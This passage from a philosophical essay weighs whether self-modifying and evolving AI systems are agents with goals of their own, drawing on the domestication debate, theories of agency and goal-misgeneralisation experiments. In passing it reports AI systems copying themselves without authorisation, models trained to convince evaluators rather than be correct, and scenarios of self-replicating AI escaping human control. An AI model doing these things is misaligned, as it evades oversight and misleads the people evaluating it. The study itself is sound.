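Boudry applied the domestication argument to the new paper in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and PNAS published a condensed version in July 2026. His central claim is that the danger depends on which traits selection favours and on who decides which systems get copied, as he wrote in an earlier version for general readers, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had described the Darwin Gödel Machine as moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replied that it is still a case of breeding, because its designers chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce.

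He replied to the argument about cognitive ability that developers have improved chess programs for decades, until the programs far surpassed the best human players, without making them any harder to control. He argued that a drive to dominate does not come with intelligence, and that either someone must program it or blind selection must produce it over thousands of generations. The chess example shows that greater ability need not weaken control. But a chess program can act only on a chessboard, whereas companies now select agents for skill at writing code and operating computers. Those skills would help an agent get around a restriction, whatever its reason for doing so.

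The two sides also disagree about models whose weights anyone can download. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that so many users, hobbyists and rivals copy and modify these models that the result resembles an ecosystem more than a farm. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops without a central plan. He argues that breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AI will develop in one direction. If some of them breed AI to be addictive or to attack computers, he says, the harm comes from human intentions. He is right about deliberate misuse, but a market can also favour a trait that no buyer or seller wants, as the token market did.

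*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeding can go wrong because tests of complex AI systems are inevitably "phenotypic", meaning that they examine what a system does, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails badly once in a million uses. Ten thousand tests would have about a 1% chance of revealing the fault, but a product with a billion uses a day would fail about a thousand times daily. The paper adds that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the problem worse. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation, and says that this copying did not result from evolution but could make the ecosystem scenario possible.

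Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that developers may see only behaviour, but says the same was true of breeders, who produced obedient dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The comparison works for faults that show up often and do limited damage, since a breeder can stop breeding from a vicious dog after its first bite, but not for a fault that is catastrophic the first time it appears, which is the case that worries Müller and colleagues.

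Both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating AI. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious harm. Boudry objects that the principle ignores the benefits people lose when they reject a technology. He also expects feral AI to lead to a long arms race, as computer viruses have, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But the bacteria that first filled the atmosphere with oxygen made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier organisms, and Boudry himself notes that humans hunted several large species to extinction.

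Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, turn the dispute into a set of checks. They would have assessors examine five properties of an AI system and the software around it:

- whether it can replicate or start new instances by itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
- whether it has ways to vary, such as rewriting or merging
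- whether rewards, benchmarks, markets or the need to evade removal select among the variants
- whether it can reach browsers, cloud computers, robots or other parts of the outside world

An office agent with a memory and a web browser might have several of these properties, but it would lack the first if only its owner could start another copy. Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to record the ancestry of each version, and would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. The prohibitions are clear, but Rana and Singh give no scale for the five properties, so assessors would still have to judge how much evolvability to allow.

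### Viruses, dogs and computer worms

Viruses evolve by natural selection, and people have only limited control over their spread. In centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. Yet a virus has no aims. The rabies virus changes an animal's behaviour because variants that did so left more copies. Evolution can therefore produce something harmful and hard to control that is not an agent in any ordinary sense.

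Breeding changed which goals dogs tend to pursue, but it did not make them agents, since the wolves they descend from already pursued goals. Dogs also stayed under human control as they evolved, because breeders decided which dogs would have puppies. Breeders can control a breed this way and still lose control of a particular dog when it slips its lead.

A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network, can spread beyond its author's control without evolving. Boudry and Friederich observe that most computer viruses, which also copy themselves, lack any source of variation. Some viruses alter their own code to hide from antivirus software, but they evolve only if later copies inherit the more successful disguises. Conversely, the programs in Tierra evolved without human breeders, but inside a computer that its owner could switch off.

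The worm also shows that the causal thesis, that people lost control because the systems change themselves, can get the order of events wrong. In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems would have to start reproducing outside human control before blind selection could shape them. Evolution would not have caused that first loss of control, but it could make control much harder to regain, because each incomplete attempt to remove the systems would leave behind the copies best able to survive the next attempt.

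## What agency is and which AI systems have it

Something can have large effects on the world without being an agent. The rabies virus, for example, changes how mammals behave without pursuing any aim. According to the agency thesis, AI systems pursue goals and choose their own actions. Whether that is true depends on what it takes to have a goal, which philosophers disagree about.

Wong points out in *Interrogating artificial agency* that philosophers of action have mostly studied healthy adult humans, whose agency nobody doubts, and asked why raising a hand to greet someone is an action but a reflex kick of the knee is not. With an AI system, the first question is whether it can act at all. Researchers can try to answer that by observing what the system does or by studying how it works inside.

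Five machines make useful test cases:

- A thermostat turns on the heating when the temperature falls below a set level.
- A chess program searches ahead using rules that programmers wrote, and never changes.
- A lift records when and where people call it, and learns where to wait.
- A language-model agent with fixed weights fixes software bugs by running commands and reading the results. It keeps nothing from one task to the next.
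- A second language-model agent does the same work, but after each task it also rewrites its own harness, meaning its instructions, memory and tools.

### Beliefs, desires and the intentional stance

The standard philosophical account of action comes from Donald Davidson. *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin, 2020) summarises his view that behaviour is an action only if the agent does it intentionally and for reasons, and the right beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. A woman who opens the fridge because she wants milk and believes there is some inside meets these conditions. The phrase "in the right way" rules out accidents caused by a desire. If a waiter wants to smash a plate, and the thought makes him so nervous that the plate slips, his desire caused the fall but he did not act on it.

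Longin argues that AI systems fail Davidson's conditions because their representations of the world come from their developers and do not arise within the system. That is true of the thermostat and the chess program, whose designers decided what each internal state would stand for, but less clearly true of systems that learn. Longin also says that developers give these systems a learning method and an environment, and that the systems then develop internal representations themselves.

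Philosophers also disagree about whether language models have beliefs. At a May 2026 symposium on agency held by IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi said that these models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce patterns in linguistic data (Facal, 2026, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*). *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) uses a less demanding notion of belief, roughly information that a system can combine with different goals and revise given new evidence. A coding agent that looks for a bug in one file, runs a test and then turns to another file behaves as if it had such beliefs, though its behaviour alone can't show that it does.

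Asking an AI system for its reasons doesn't settle whether it has agency either. Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the agent can say, from its own point of view, why it acted. A language model will readily give reasons, but Timaite and Castelle note in *Agents without Agency* that it is doubtful whether such explanations are connected to the model's earlier outputs.

Daniel Dennett's account requires much less. Taking the intentional stance towards a system means predicting its behaviour by assuming it has beliefs and goals. In Dung's summary, a system has a goal if attributing that goal helps people predict, understand or control what it does, and it needs no deeper mental state. Goals are still objective on this account, because the patterns in the system's behaviour exist whether or not anyone notices them.

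The chess program has goals by this test, since an opponent can often predict its moves by assuming it wants to capture the queen. A pocket calculator has none, because it doesn't keep seeking out any particular state. The thermostat is a borderline case. It restores the temperature after someone opens a window, but "it switches on below 19 degrees" predicts its behaviour just as well as "it wants the room to be warm". The lift passes more easily. If a canteen opens on the eighth floor, anyone who assumes the lift aims to shorten waits can predict, without knowing its program, that it will soon be waiting there at lunchtime. Both language-model agents pass, because they try something else when a command fails.

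Dennett's test works well for predicting what a machine will do next. Davidson's test better distinguishes action from mere behaviour, but Longin notes that it may exclude children and much of what adults do out of habit.

### Systems that maintain themselves

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed three conditions for agency, which apply to organisms far simpler than people. Longin explains them as follows:

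- Individuality: the system itself, and not an outside observer, distinguishes it from its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its activity and actively regulates how it interacts with its surroundings.
- Normativity: the system regulates that interaction according to goals or norms that it generates itself.

A living cell meets all three conditions. It builds the membrane that separates it from its surroundings and controls what passes through. If it does this badly, it dies, so some outcomes are good or bad for the cell itself. By contrast, a factory makes a thermostat's casing, and a householder chooses the temperature it maintains.

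Longin argues that AI systems do meet the conditions, because developers program them to distinguish themselves from their environment and interact with it, they use computing resources to change it, and they have goals such as reducing error or increasing reward. But the normativity condition requires goals that the system generates itself, and people programmed these. At the IVADO symposium, Barandiaran said that current AI lacks the self-maintaining organisation of living things and might be better understood as intelligence without agency. Clémence Bergerot, who studies reinforcement learning, took a middle position at the symposium, saying that such systems have rudimentary forms of the three features but that designers still specify their goals and limit what they can do.

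The agent that rewrites its harness comes closest of the five to having agency, because it makes some of its own parts. But it would continue to exist if it never changed anything, and someone else usually sets its measure of success.

### Goals that come from learning

Another approach is to ask how a system came to behave as it does. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts if it has learned to respond to some feature of its environment through an internal state that tracks that feature. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets this condition. So does AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Butlin thinks the theory is too broad because AlexNet performs a function, as a heart does, but does not pursue a goal.

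AlexNet used supervised learning. After each picture, it received the correct label, and its answer did not affect which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward instead of the correct answer, and its actions affect the situation it faces next. To do well, it often has to take an action that earns nothing now but has instrumental value because it makes a later reward possible.

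On Butlin's account, a system is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. First, learning must help explain why the system, at least sometimes, responds to different inputs with different outputs. Second, the process that produces those responses must be sensitive to instrumental value. This means that information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, and that the process works to increase a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

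Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, shows how a process can be sensitive in this way. The system stores an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each action, it calculates the error in its estimate:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the system has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that discounts future rewards. If the error is positive, the action turned out better than expected and the system raises its estimate. Suppose a game-playing program goes from a hall to a cellar and then to a treasure room. It first raises its estimate for the move from the cellar. The next time it goes from the hall to the cellar, it raises its estimate for that move too, although the move earned nothing by itself. Eventually the program goes to the cellar because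 it can reach the treasure from there.

The thermostat fails Butlin's test because it doesn't learn. The chess program looks many moves ahead, but it also fails because programmers supplied its model of the game and it never learns. A program such as AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, would pass.

Whether the lift is an agent depends on how it learns. If it only learns to predict where the next call will come from, it is like AlexNet. It might also try out different waiting floors and keep a separate average waiting time for each. Butlin says that systems that solve this kind of problem are not generally agents, since they do not have to exploit the effects of their actions on later situations. But if the lift learns through reinforcement that moving down empty at 8:50 puts it in a better position for the nine o'clock rush, it is an agent.

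Learning to predict the next word of existing texts does not make a language model an agent, because its predictions do not change what comes next in the text. Developers can then train the model by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks such as fixing a bug, where each command affects its next input and the reward depends on whether it fixes the bug. A model trained this way appears to meet both conditions for agency. On Butlin's account, it remains an agent even if its weights never change again, because agency depends on the learning that produced its behaviour, not on whether it can still learn.

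The agent that rewrites its harness may also qualify in another way. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents revised their own code after reading logs of the results of their commands, and the control program favoured versions that succeeded at whole tasks. This process arguably meets Butlin's conditions even if the model has only learned to predict text. The agent would then be the model and the harness together. An agent would not qualify merely by saving a note about its user's preferred spelling.

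Butlin's emphasis on history means that a system can behave exactly like an agent without being one. If developers used supervised learning to train a copy that behaved just like a reinforcement-learning agent, the copy would not be an agent by this account. An exact replica of an adult human that came together by chance would not be one at first either. Butlin accepts both conclusions because the same behaviour can have different explanations. But someone supervising the reinforcement-learning agent and its copy would need the same precautions for both, and Dennett's test is more useful for that purpose.

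### Agency in degrees

Dung argues that no single condition covers everything people want to explain by calling something an agent. His account describes a system by its position on five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: it seeks out certain states in many situations and maintains them despite disturbances. At a higher level, it chooses actions by working out how valuable their results would be.
- Autonomy: it can start acting without anyone's intervention. At a higher level, it also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in.
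- Efficacy: it affects the world without someone else having to act for it.
- Planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, using instrumental relations that it has learned.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons, which may require the ability to reflect on those reasons and to endorse or reject them.

A system must be at least minimally goal-directed to count as an agent. A robot that moved at random could get around without help, but it would not be an agent, because its movements would serve no purpose.

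The intentionality dimension is the hardest to apply. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement-learning systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can reasonably count as acting for reasons. Dung replies that searching ahead in this way is only the higher level of goal-directedness, and that philosophers usually expect more of someone who acts for a reason.

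Dung says that one system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this standard, neither the lift nor the coding agent has more agency overall if the lift has more direct effects on the physical world and the coding agent is better at planning. The language-model agent that rewrites its harness has more agency than the other language-model agent because it learns from its own experience, as long as its changes don't make it score lower on another dimension.

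Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, also treat agency as a matter of degree. Their seven dimensions are representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch responds to its surroundings but has very little agency. They see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner is a limited agent if it learns a map of the room and starts up periodically to check for dust. Language-model agents score higher. When asked to buy a cinema ticket, one might look up film times and reviews, consider what the user has liked before, and buy the ticket. Chai and Railton add that people still specify most of the goals, while the systems mainly choose the steps towards them.

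The table gives the verdicts on all five machines. Most verdicts are inferences from the conditions, because the philosophers rarely discuss these exact cases. The column for the three conditions follows Barandiaran's strict reading, but AI systems meet all three on Longin's looser reading.

| | Beliefs and desires (Davidson) | Intentional stance (Dennett) | Three conditions (Barandiaran) | Learned instrumental value (Butlin) | Five dimensions (Dung) |
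|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Borderline | No | No | Minimal at most |
| Chess program with fixed rules | No | Yes | No | No | Goal-directed, little else |
| Lift that learns | No | Yes | No | Depends how it learns | Goal-directed, effective, some learning |
| Language-model agent, fixed weights | Disputed | Yes | No | Yes, after suitable reinforcement learning | Goal-directed, effective, able to plan |
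| Language-model agent that rewrites its harness | Disputed | Yes | No | Yes, possibly without such training | The same, with more autonomy |
| Is learning necessary? | No | No | No | Yes | Only for planning and high autonomy |
| Is learning sufficient? | No | No | No | No | No |

On all of these accounts, a system needs more than learning to be an agent, since a picture classifier or a spam filter can learn without pursuing anything. Only Butlin's account requires learning, and learning that ended before the system's release is enough. A company could therefore release an agent that never changes again, or a system that changes itself but is not an agent. If some current AI systems are agents, it is mainly because of the kind of training people gave them. The ability to change themselves afterwards mostly adds to agency they already have.

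### Moral agency, autonomy and consciousness

A coding agent can be an agent in Dennett's or Butlin's sense without understanding right and wrong. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) distinguish between minimal and moral agents. A minimal agent has mental states such as beliefs, desires or intentions, and can reason, decide and act on its own. A moral agent can also recognise moral reasons and act on them. They treat autonomous machines as minimal agents for most purposes, and organisations such as companies and states as moral agents. A company can be an agent in its own right because its decision procedures may produce a decision that none of its members directly supports.

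Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's minimal agent needs more than a robot vacuum cleaner has. At the IVADO symposium, the philosopher Jeff Sebo proposed three levels of agency. Minimal agency involves pursuing goals and adapting to the environment. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency adds the ability to assess one's own beliefs and desires and revise them in light of reasons. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's minimal agent belongs at Sebo's intentional level. Whether language models reach that level depends on the disputed question of whether they have beliefs.

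Language models can discuss moral reasons fluently, but a moral agent must also act on them. Even good behaviour doesn't establish moral competence, as the coding agent that refused far fewer harmful requests after some ordinary bug fixing shows. A person who knew why the requests were wrong would be unlikely to forget it after learning some debugging strategies. People do lose their scruples, however, so the agent's change is evidence that its moral competence was shallow, but doesn't prove that it had none.

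Engineers and philosophers mean different things by autonomy. In the engineering sense, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use, a machine is autonomous if it decides and acts without human oversight or intervention. People still design, build and regulate it, but nobody operates it. A coding agent that works overnight without asking for approval is autonomous in this sense. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also say that semi-autonomous machines, which still depend on operators, are not even minimal agents. That seems too strict, because a user could then turn a coding agent into an agent merely by switching off its requests for approval.

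An agent is autonomous in the philosophical sense if it governs itself by its own goals. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this from self-regulation. A single-celled organism regulates itself, but its reaction to light seems to depend entirely on the kind of organism it is, not on individual learning. Learning from experience may therefore be necessary for self-government, but that would not settle whether goals acquired in training can be a system's own.

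None of the five accounts explicitly requires consciousness, in the sense of there being something it is like to be the system. Dung leaves consciousness out of his account because it is so hard to investigate that including it would make every claim about agency equally uncertain. The most sophisticated kinds of agency may still turn out to require it. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have conscious experiences, but they acknowledge that very little is known about what produces such experiences. They find it more plausible that AI has the beginnings of access consciousness, the ability to represent one's own internal states and use that information to guide one's actions.

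### Sceptical views and replies

In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Luciano Floridi (2023) argues that AI systems are agents but are not intelligent. He says people have "liberated agency from intelligence" by building systems that act successfully without understanding anything. He contrasts ChatGPT with a sea wave, which has effects but cannot learn to have better ones, and he connects ChatGPT's ability to learn with the reinforcement learning that its developers used. As evidence that such systems understand nothing, he cites their mistakes in simple arithmetic and ChatGPT's failure to say that the only daughter of Laura's mother is Laura.

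Those mistakes are weak evidence about current models, which can complete long software tasks. Floridi could reply that even long, complicated successes are not evidence of understanding, but then a failed riddle was never strong evidence against it. He and Barandiaran disagree less than it seems, although his slogan sounds like the opposite of Barandiaran's "intelligence without agency". Both think a machine can perform well without a mind like an animal's, but Floridi calls that performance agency and Barandiaran calls it intelligence.

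*From AI to Octopi and Back* challenges three criteria for agency that Floridi had earlier proposed with the computer scientist Jeff Sanders: interactivity, autonomy and adaptivity. It argues that an octopus's tentacle meets all three but is not an agent. The example is a useful warning that a part can behave in complicated ways without being an agent. It applies well to a language model that only drafts replies for a person to send. It is less convincing for a coding agent that works through a long task alone, because it is harder to identify a larger agent that the system might be part of.

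Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency depends on how people treat one another and is not a property of an individual system. Agency involves flexibility, which includes controlling one's behaviour and anticipating how others will react. It also involves accountability, which means that others can praise or blame one's behaviour, ask for reasons, and recognise one's rights and duties. On this view, people should ask who treats a model as an agent, in what setting and with what consequences, because it makes no sense to measure how much agency the model has.

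They also give a political reason for caution. A company that persuades the public that its product is an agent may be able to shift blame onto the product. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly argues that describing an autonomous weapon as deciding whom to kill hides the people who authorised it. It also argues that linking several AI systems does not create agency, because the systems coordinate under rules that people designed and do not take on commitments for which others can hold them accountable.

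These arguments are a good reason not to let the word "agent" settle who is responsible, but they are less persuasive as an account of what agency is. A wild octopus hunts crabs whether or not anyone holds it accountable, and an engineer needs to know whether a program will look for a way around a blocked command before anyone decides how to treat it. Dung adds that superficial features, such as a robot's appearance, make people's attributions of agency unreliable. Chai and Railton note that the law already holds companies accountable without supposing that they have a unified mind, and they think it could treat AI agents in a similar way. That would satisfy part of Timaite and Castelle's condition, though they would also want to know who would pay any fine imposed on an AI agent.

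Timaite and Castelle also say that blaming a current model would seem pointless, because it cannot keep learning. An agent that saves criticism to its memory and acts on it the following week can learn from blame in a limited way. It still would not owe anyone an explanation, and they ask whether anyone would give such an agent a present and expect one in return.

The most demanding sceptics say that an agent must be alive, or at least have something at stake. Barandiaran told the IVADO symposium that genuine agents maintain themselves and that outcomes matter to them. Marion Korosec-Serfaty, who studies how people work with AI, drew on Aristotle's distinction between natural things, which have a source of purpose within them, and artefacts, which get theirs from someone else. Other participants asked whether vulnerability and mortality shape agency. They did not agree on whether an agent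 needs a body.

Dung replies that a theory of agency should not rule out artificial agents in advance because of their origin or material. Otherwise, a machine that matched a human in all its behaviour and internal functions would not count as an agent, which he finds implausible. This is an argument against requiring agents to be made of flesh and blood, but not against Barandiaran, who can say that self-maintenance is one of the functions the machine would have to match. Sebo warned the symposium against applying stricter standards to AI than to humans, whose goals also depend on biology and upbringing. That answers the objection that AI gets its goals from outside, but it does not show that anything matters to the AI.

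In the simulated market for language-model agents, the agents' survival depended on their earnings, but none of them did anything to keep themselves going. An agent that tracked its funds and changed its behaviour to keep paying for its servers would come closer to having something at stake in the sense Barandiaran requires. Whether it met that requirement would depend on how much paying for a server resembles a cell rebuilding its own membrane.

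## Whether a learned goal is the system's own

An AI system can be an agent and still pursue only goals that people gave it. The case for thinking that learning changes this runs as follows:

1. The designers did not put this goal or strategy into the system.
2. The system acquired it through its own history of learning.
3. Whatever an agent acquires through its own history is its own.
4. Therefore the agency is the system's and not its designers'.

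If a girl comes to love chess by playing it at school, that love is hers, even if her parents have no interest in the game. Whether the same holds for an AI system depends partly on what it has learned, since it may have learned a new strategy for reaching someone else's goal rather than a new goal.

### Learned means and learned ends

When a system learns a new means, it finds a new way to reach a goal that someone else set. *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz, 2016) describes a program that starts in a small maze and receives a reward only when it reaches a marked square that its designers chose. At first it wanders for several hundred moves. After training, it reaches the square in about 15 moves by a route nobody programmed. The shortest possible route takes 14.

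Unwelcome behaviour, too, can be a learned means to the goal a system was given. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. The training rewarded approval, and the systems had found a new way to get it. Like Wiener's bottle factory, this is an example of what the report calls goal misspecification, in which the goal people give a system is an imperfect proxy for the one they have in mind.

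The usual evidence that AI systems learn new goals is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The best-known demonstration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

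In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than any pursuit of the coin.

"Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not favour either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. This ambiguity also makes the learned goal hard to identify. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable to test whether their agent was heading for it. The agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

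A means can also turn into an end. In another of their games, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

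A newer experiment suggests that learned preferences can be quite orderly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained most of them again with another object. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some in colours or shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first. Although the agents had never been trained to choose between two objects, a single score for each object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing.

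Features that the agents learned to value in the first round kept some of their value after the second, so the agents did not simply pursue whatever they had learned last. Reversing the order of the rounds could significantly change an agent's final preferences. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts these preferences from the training history alone.

These are small agents in simple games, and the evidence for language models is harder to interpret. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) relates goal misgeneralisation to cases where further training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, makes a language model misbehave much more widely. The model may have acquired a new goal or learned to imitate a certain kind of character.

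Designers who say they did not put a goal into the system are therefore right that they did not intend it, but the goal still resulted from their choices. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent could find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the last fifth of it. If methods like Brown and Young's come to work on larger systems, designers will also find it harder to say they could not have known.

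### Ownership through learning

Räz argues that an agent must control its behaviour, and that it gains this control by learning. He is interested in a thin kind of agency, which requires an agent to own the mechanism that produces its actions but not to have reasons or intentions. His example is Projective Simulation, a reinforcement-learning model that chooses an output by moving at random through a network. Learning changes the probability of each step.

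In the simplest version, a defender has to block an attacker who moves left or right along a line. The attacker shows an arrow before each move, but the defender does not start out knowing what the arrows mean. Each pairing of an arrow *s* with a move *a* has a weight, h(*s*, *a*), and the probability that the defender makes a given move is:

p(*a* | *s*) = h(*s*, *a*) / [h(*s*, left) + h(*s*, right)]

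All the weights start at 1, so the defender is equally likely to choose either move at first. If the defender never forgets, each successful block adds 1 to the weight of the pairing it used. After one success with the right arrow, the chance of the correct response to that arrow rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after nine successes it is 10/11.

Räz does not count the first moves as actions, because the designers fixed everything about them except the random choice. After training, the probabilities come from the defender's own experience. He compares this learning defender with two that cannot acquire a mechanism of their own, one hard-wired to respond correctly and one that always moves at random. If the attacker reverses the meaning of the arrows, the hard-wired defender fails every time. The success rate of a learning defender that gradually forgets drops from over 90% to under 10%, then recovers.

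The contrast gives the argument from learning less support than it needs. Räz claims only that learning is necessary for agency, and he calls the defender's agency "very rudimentary". He also denies agency to a defender that tries one move and switches if it fails, because its designers decided in advance how it would respond to every possible history. But the formula above also fixes in advance how every history will change the probabilities. The difference seems to be one of degree, and it is the same one Turing noticed between a learning machine's fixed rules and the rules it rewrites. Räz accepts that the simple defender does not control its learning rule or its network's structure, and he describes later versions that add to their own structure.

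Even if the defender's mechanism is its own, what it has learned is a means to a goal that its designers chose when they decided to reward it for blocking the attacker.

### Designed and manipulated people

Philosophers have tested whether a person's history makes her goals her own by imagining people whose histories someone else arranged. De Marco and Cyr (2024) review the main cases in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. Most are set in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future.

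In Alfred Mele's zygote case, a goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in 30 years. She knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe, so she can create a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie develops his values and makes his decisions during an ordinary life, but many people judge that he is not responsible for the act Diana planned. If they are right, a person can acquire a goal through his own history and still not be responsible for acting on it.

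Derk Pereboom's argument uses four versions of a story in which Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum's reasoning egoistic just before he decides. In the second, they have programmed him in advance to reason that way. In the third, he learned to reason that way from the egoistic society he grew up in. In the fourth, he came to reason that way in an ordinary deterministic world, without manipulation. Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring versions differ in a way that matters to Plum's responsibility, so if Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists press the button, he is not responsible in the ordinary world either. Michael McKenna reverses the argument. He says an open-minded person should be undecided about the ordinary Plum, and so should also be undecided about the manipulated one.

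These cases are mainly about responsibility, but they also bear on ownership. The philosopher John Martin Fischer has suggested that people who excuse a manipulated agent are really noticing that the agent lacks autonomy, which he thinks responsibility does not require.

Incompatibilists, who hold that nobody in a deterministic universe is free or responsible, would conclude that learning cannot make a deterministic machine responsible for pursuing its goals. They would say the same of people if human choices are determined. Some incompatibilists think that people act freely because their choices are not determined, but adding randomness to a machine would not obviously make it responsible. In another of the cases, brainwashers give a kind woman a killer's values, and which of two neighbours she kills is left to chance. She still does not seem responsible.

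Compatibilists, who think that responsibility can exist in a deterministic universe, disagree about whether an agent's origins affect how freely it acts. Harry Frankfurt held that they don't. On his view, a machine with the right mental capacities could act freely on its goals whether it had learned them or its makers had installed them. Other compatibilists give history more weight, as does Mele's account of autonomy. In one of Mele's examples, a dean wants a philosopher called Beth to work as hard as her colleague Ann, and hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Both women now approve of their values on reflection, but Mele considers only Ann autonomous.

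Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, apply Mele's account to machines. They grant for the sake of argument that engineers could build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They argue that its goals would still not be authentic, because engineers would have given it some goals that it could not shed. Learning would not make its goals authentic either, since the robot would need an objective, such as a reward to maximise, before it had any motivation to learn.

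People do not choose their genes or upbringing either, but Hakli and Mäkelä argue that the kind of influence is what matters. They imagine a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years he grows uncomfortable with the killing, questions his aims and becomes a peace activist. His father's influence was strong, but he could shed the values it gave him.

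The CoinRun experiment shows a weakness in Hakli and Mäkelä's argument about robots. They treat the reward function as the robot's own basic attitude, but the CoinRun agent was rewarded for collecting coins and learned to go right instead. Their conclusion may still hold, because on Mele's account an attitude can be compelled even if nobody meant to instil it. The CoinRun agent could no more question going right than it could have questioned collecting coins.

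An unintended goal is therefore not automatically the system's own. *Zygote Argument Remixed*, also by Fischer, describes the opposite case, in which Ernie's parents conceive him with the intention that he will perform a certain act 30 years later. Fischer thinks their intention is irrelevant to whether Ernie is responsible for the act. If makers' intentions do not prevent a goal from being a person's own, the lack of such intentions can hardly make a goal a machine's own.

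In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), Fischer agrees with Mele that responsibility depends on an agent's history, but favours a positive condition over a negative one. Roughly, a negative condition rules out certain histories, such as brainwashing, while a positive condition requires a history of the right kind. Learning could be part of such a history, but the condition would probably require more than an improvement in the system's score.

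The last step of the argument from learning has a separate flaw. Even if a goal is the system's own, the agency may also be its designers'. Similarly, someone who thinks Plum is responsible for the murder can still blame the neuroscientists.

### Users' goals and self-set goals

A contrary view is that a language model mostly pursues the goals its users give it. If one person asks an agent to find a cheap flight and another asks it to fix a bug, the same weights serve two goals, both from users. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) goes further and argues that existing language models and reinforcement-learning systems have no mental states and so cannot act intentionally. If that is right, current models have no goals of their own in the sense that intentional action requires.

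Groups such as companies are partly comparable to robots. Hakli and Mäkelä point out that even when a group's decisions differ from its members' views, its purpose still comes from the members and shapes how the group judges its options. They add that the comparison is imperfect because robots can act without continuous human control, while groups always depend on their members.

The view is convincing for particular tasks, but it leaves out behaviour that stays the same across users. A model may refuse certain requests from everyone, or repeat whatever scored well before, as the models in Shao and colleagues' experiment often did against users' interests. No user asked for these tendencies. They belong to the model in the sense that they explain its behaviour, but the model did not choose them.

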